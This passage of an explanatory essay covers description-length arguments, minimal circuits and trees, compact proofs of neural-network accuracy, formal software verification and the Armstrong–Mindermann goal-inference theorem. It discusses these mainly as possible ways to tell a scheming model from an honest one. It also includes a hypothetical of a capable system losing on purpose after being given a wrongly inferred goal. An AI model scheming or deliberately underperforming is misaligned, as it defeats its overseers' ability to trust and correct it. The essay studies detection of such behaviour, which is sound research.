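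Some samples are still easy. If the labels for the empty string, 0, 1 and 01 are "reject, reject, reject, accept", the argument above proves that any automaton that fits them needs at least three states. Without the label for 1, two states are enough, because the rule "accept strings that end in 1" fits the other three labels.

### Minimal trees and circuits

A decision tree tests one input bit at a time. In the earlier example with eight input bits and 40 labelled inputs, one can find the smallest tree that fits by working through all 3⁸ = 6,561 ways of fixing some bits and leaving the others free. If all the labels in a case agree, no test is needed. Otherwise, one tries each free bit as the next test, adds up the tests needed in the two smaller cases that result, and chooses the bit with the smallest total. The record of these results proves that the tree is minimal. For 20 bits there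 are 3.5 billion cases, which a computer can handle, but for 40 bits there are about 10¹⁹. When the number of bits has no fixed limit, finding the smallest tree is NP-hard.

Circuits are harder because a gate's output can feed several other gates. According to *SAT-based Circuit Local Improvement* (2021), Donald Knuth found the exact circuit size of every function of four or five bits, for circuits whose gates can compute any function of two bits. There are about 4.3 billion functions of five bits and about 10¹⁹ of six bits, and finding the exact size of even one six-bit function can be difficult.

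The usual approach is to write "some circuit with s gates computes this function" as a logical formula and give it to a SAT solver, a program that searches for a solution. For example, a circuit that adds three bits takes five gates. To certify that five is the minimum, the solver must show that the formula for four gates has no solution.

Solvers have gone further with some special forms:

- *Exact Synthesis of ESOP Forms* (2018) covers formulas that combine AND terms by exclusive or. The method accepts tables with blanks, as training data would have, and it coped with up to eight variables and 100 terms. If the solver gives up after a set amount of effort, the result may be close to minimal but has no proof.
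- *Provably optimal exact gate synthesis from a discrete gate set* (2025) applies the approach to quantum circuits and to reversible ones, whose inputs can be recovered from their outputs. It found most of the known small circuits, some of which had taken researchers 20 years to discover, and proved them optimal. It works only for small circuits.

These proofs are useful because nobody needs to keep trying to shrink a circuit that has been proved optimal. But they cover only tasks with a handful of input bits, and even the small digit-reading network described earlier has 784.

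### Comparing two models that both exist

Once people agree on a code, they can compare two models that both fit the data by computing their lengths. Suppose each example has eight input bits, and two functions fit all 40 examples: "the first four bits are all 1" and "an odd number of the first three bits are 1". Each function can be written as a decision tree, with one bit to mark each node as a question or an answer, three bits to name the input bit each question tests, and one bit to give the value of each answer. A tree with q questions then takes 6q + 2 bits. The first function needs four questions, or 26 bits, and the second needs seven, or 44 bits.

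The comparison also works for models that make mistakes, as long as the total includes the bits needed to correct them. If the 26-bit tree got two of the 40 examples wrong, it would take about 5 bits to state the number of errors and about 10 more to identify the two examples. The total would be about 41 bits, compared with about 49 for the other tree, including the bits needed to state that it makes no errors.

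In this code, the first function's tree is 18 bits shorter than the second's when both fit perfectly. A prior that halves the weight with each bit gives the shorter tree about 262,000 times the weight of the other, which anyone can check. A different code can reverse the order. If the code describes formulas with AND and exclusive-or gates, using a similar number of bits per gate, the first function needs three gates and 22 bits, while the second needs two gates and 16 bits.

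The comparison also covers only the two functions that someone wrote down. A third function, such as "copy the fourth bit", might fit the same 40 examples with a tree of 8 bits. Likewise, writing out one schemer and one honest model in full would show only which of those two is shorter.

Researchers can also compare explanations of a single network. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) examines small networks trained to combine elements of a group, such as rotations or ways of reordering objects. It turns its own explanation and earlier ones into proofs that the networks reach at least a certain accuracy. Its explanation guarantees higher accuracy with shorter proofs. That is good evidence that this explanation is better than the earlier ones, though an even better one may exist.

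### Proving a network's accuracy

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) developed this way of judging explanations in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained 151 single-layer transformers, each with about 8,300 parameters, to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. There are 64⁴ possible inputs, or about 16.8 million, so one can prove a network's exact accuracy by running it on all of them.

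A shorter proof requires some understanding of how the network works. Gross and colleagues found that the networks attend more to larger numbers and copy whatever they attend to. Each increase of 1 in a number multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4, so 50 gets about 41 times as much attention as 47.

Each proof has two parts. One is a general argument that a certain calculation never overestimates the accuracy of any network of this design. The other is a record of that calculation for the weights of a particular network. Since the record is by far the longer part, the number of arithmetic operations serves as a measure of the proof's length. These are averages over the 151 networks:

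| Method | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also treat all much smaller numbers alike and assume the worst | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder way of adding up worst cases | 2 million | 34.9% |

The second method uses the fact that attention takes a weighted average. For example, the network is right on the input 12, 7, 50, 30 if it is right on all inputs that end in 30 and contain only 50, 30 and either 12 or 7. The proof therefore needs about four million times fewer operations than running the network on every input, and the guarantee falls by less than 5 percentage points.

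The last two rows differ in how they compute a lower bound on a sum. Suppose one term is 10 in case A and 0 in case B, while the other is 0 in case A and either 9 or 11 in case B. The weaker method adds the lowest value of each term and gets 0 + 0 = 0, although the sum is never below 9. The better method first moves the second term's average for each case into the first term. The first term is then 10 in both cases and the remainder is at least −1, so the bound is 10 − 1 = 9. This adds almost no computation and doubles the guaranteed accuracy.

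None of these guarantees requires a proof that the network, the explanation or the proof is the shortest possible. They also hold with certainty for the network in question, unlike the statistical bounds on generalisation, which can fail with a small probability. But they concern average accuracy over uniformly random inputs. A guarantee of 95.3 per cent allows errors on almost 800,000 of the 16.8 million inputs, and an adversary might choose one of those.

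### Why larger networks are difficult

The main obstacle Gross and colleagues identified is noise that nobody can explain. When they simplified each of several matrices in a network, the errors were small and mostly cancelled out. But without an explanation for why the errors cancel, a proof has to allow for the worst combination, and the guarantee became worthless. More layers make this worse. If each layer could double the previous layer's error and add 0.01 of its own, the bound would be about 10 after ten layers and over 10 million after thirty, even if the actual error stayed tiny.

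Later work has extended the method in several ways. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) applies it to a network that adds numbers on a clock face and has a type of layer that the first networks lacked. It finds that this layer approximates an integral, so the layer's behaviour can be bounded from its weights without evaluating it on every input.

People wrote these proofs by hand for each task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes how to construct them from a crosscoder, a tool trained to represent the activity in many layers of a network as a combination of features. The proof treats the strongest feature at each neuron exactly and assumes the worst case for how the others interact with it. In ordinary crosscoders, the strongest feature accounts for only about 30 per cent of a neuron's input. A training penalty raised this to 80 per cent, while the crosscoder's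 error grew by about 20 per cent. For a language model with 33 million parameters, the method gives useful bounds on single layers but not yet on the whole model.

*BlockCert* (2025) proves less, but it works on a model with 1.1 billion parameters. It measures the error in each block of the model and combines these errors into a bound on the total error, using a theorem that a computer has checked. But the bound isn't guaranteed for all inputs, because the errors are measured on a sample of inputs and nobody has proved the theorem's assumption about how much each block can amplify them.

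Other researchers look for a small part of a network that provably gives the same answers as the whole network over some range of inputs, and they can prove that part minimal. It is again minimal only within a restricted class, the finitely many parts of that network. As of August 2026, both this approach and accuracy proofs worked only on small models, according to *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026).

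### Proofs about ordinary software

Proofs have scaled much better for ordinary software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of compiled code from 123 open-source libraries, in a project with the company Theorem. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) adds that the work took a few weeks, whereas verifying the seL4 operating system kernel took about twenty person-years.

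The libraries already had fuzz tests, small programs that feed a library random data to see whether it crashes. For each of 239 tests, Claude had to prove that the program finishes normally on every input under 64 megabytes, with no memory error or failed check. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits. If Claude found a bug, it patched the library and proved the property for the new version. A small, independent program then checked each proof, so nobody had to trust Claude or read the proofs. The proof for a typical program of 18,000 instructions runs to about 600,000 lines, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026).

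No general method can decide whether an arbitrary program ever finishes or crashes. Limits on input and memory make the question decidable in principle, but trying every input is impractical. The proofs were possible because people write libraries to work, and there is usually a reason why a library works. If there isn't, one can change the program, whereas nobody can change a string to make its complexity provable. Some attempts still failed, and Anthropic is publishing the specifications that Claude couldn't prove.

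The proofs cover less than the phrase "verified library" suggests. *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu et al., 2026) gives the example of a library that reads data in pieces. Its fuzz test opens a stream, reads up to 64 bytes once and closes it, and one can prove that this never crashes. But a program that reads 40 bytes twice from a 64-byte stream gets 16 bytes from beyond the end, because the library doesn't subtract what it has already read. Lim and colleagues propose tests that cover every permitted sequence of calls, and have released them for 29 libraries. Proofs for these tests are harder because the sequences can be arbitrarily long.

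*Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) concludes that people should name the properties they have proved instead of calling software "formally verified". Anyone relying on such a proof must still trust the proof checker and the mathematical models of the processor and operating system.

The same tools could prove that the code running a neural network never crashes, but that proof would not show whether the network's answers are honest. To prove honesty, someone would first have to define it precisely enough to state a theorem. The template that Gross and colleagues use works with any formally defined score, but so far nobody has formally defined a score for scheming. The missing definition and the unexplained noise are separate obstacles from Chaitin's theorem.

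### Whether the simplest explanation would reveal a model's goals

Suppose someone could certify the simplest explanation of a model's behaviour after all. One might hope to read the model's goals from it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, give a reason to doubt this. They study how to infer what a person wants from what the person does, when people don't always act in their own interest. They split behaviour into a goal and a planner, which is a rule that turns any goal into actions. For a chess player who usually plays well but sometimes blunders, the possible splits include:

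| Goal | Planner |
|---|---|
| To win | Good, with some blunders |
| None | Makes these moves whatever the goal is |
| To make exactly these moves | Perfect |
| To avoid exactly these moves | Always does the worst thing for its goal |
| To lose | Plays as the first planner would if its goal were the opposite |

All five produce the same moves in every position, so observation cannot distinguish them. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that simplicity doesn't distinguish them well either. Suppose the shortest program for the player's behaviour takes 10,000 bits. Applying a split's planner to its goal gives the behaviour, and if this step takes 50 bits, no split can be shorter than 9,950 bits. Turning the behaviour into a planner that ignores its goal might take another 50 bits, for a total of 10,050. The split with no goal is therefore within 100 bits of the simplest one, and similar arguments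 apply to the third and fourth rows. The first and last rows differ only by two minus signs, so their complexities are almost equal.

The proof converts one description into another, so it doesn't require the value of any of these complexities. The conversions must be short in the description language.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible split is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones. A sensible split has to specify how strong each of a person's biases is, for example how much an irrelevant number changes what the person will pay for wine or chocolate. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake, so the behaviour alone may not determine the answer. These reasons are plausible, but a proof would need a lower bound on the complexity of every sensible split, and nobody has a formal definition of "sensible".

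Counting running time doesn't help, because a planner that ignores its goal is about as fast as the behaviour itself. Requiring the goal and planner to be similarly complex would exclude the three degenerate splits in the table, but a mixture that uses one of them in half of all situations and another in the rest could still meet the requirement.

The theorem applies only partly to neural networks. It assumes that the model's behaviour in every possible situation is already known. A schemer and an honest model behave differently in some situations, so they compute different functions, and one function may well be simpler than the other. The theorem is about inferring a model's goal once its function is fixed, so it can't be used to predict which of the two models training would produce. Even an honest model's function has a nearly minimal split in which the goal takes almost no bits, so the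 function alone can't establish that schemers have shorter goals than honest models. Hubinger's comparison needs goals that are represented inside the network.

A wrong split is harmless as long as people use it only to predict the behaviour it was built from, but it becomes dangerous if they extract the goal and give it to a more capable system. For example, a planner that is good at chess would lose on purpose if given the goal in the last row.

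Researchers can inspect a network's algorithm as well as its behaviour, which they cannot do with people. Armstrong and Mindermann show why the algorithm matters with an example in which Alice, playing poker against Bob, decides to call. One algorithm estimates her chances from the cards and calls if she will probably win, so she seems to want the money. Another estimates her chances from Bob's confident manner and calls if she will probably lose, so she seems to want to please Bob. Reading the code would show which algorithm she uses, provided its variables mean what their names suggest. Much of the work of interpreting a network is establishing what its variables mean. The shortest program for Alice's decision in this hand just prints "call". It contains neither estimate, so it offers no evidence about what she wants.
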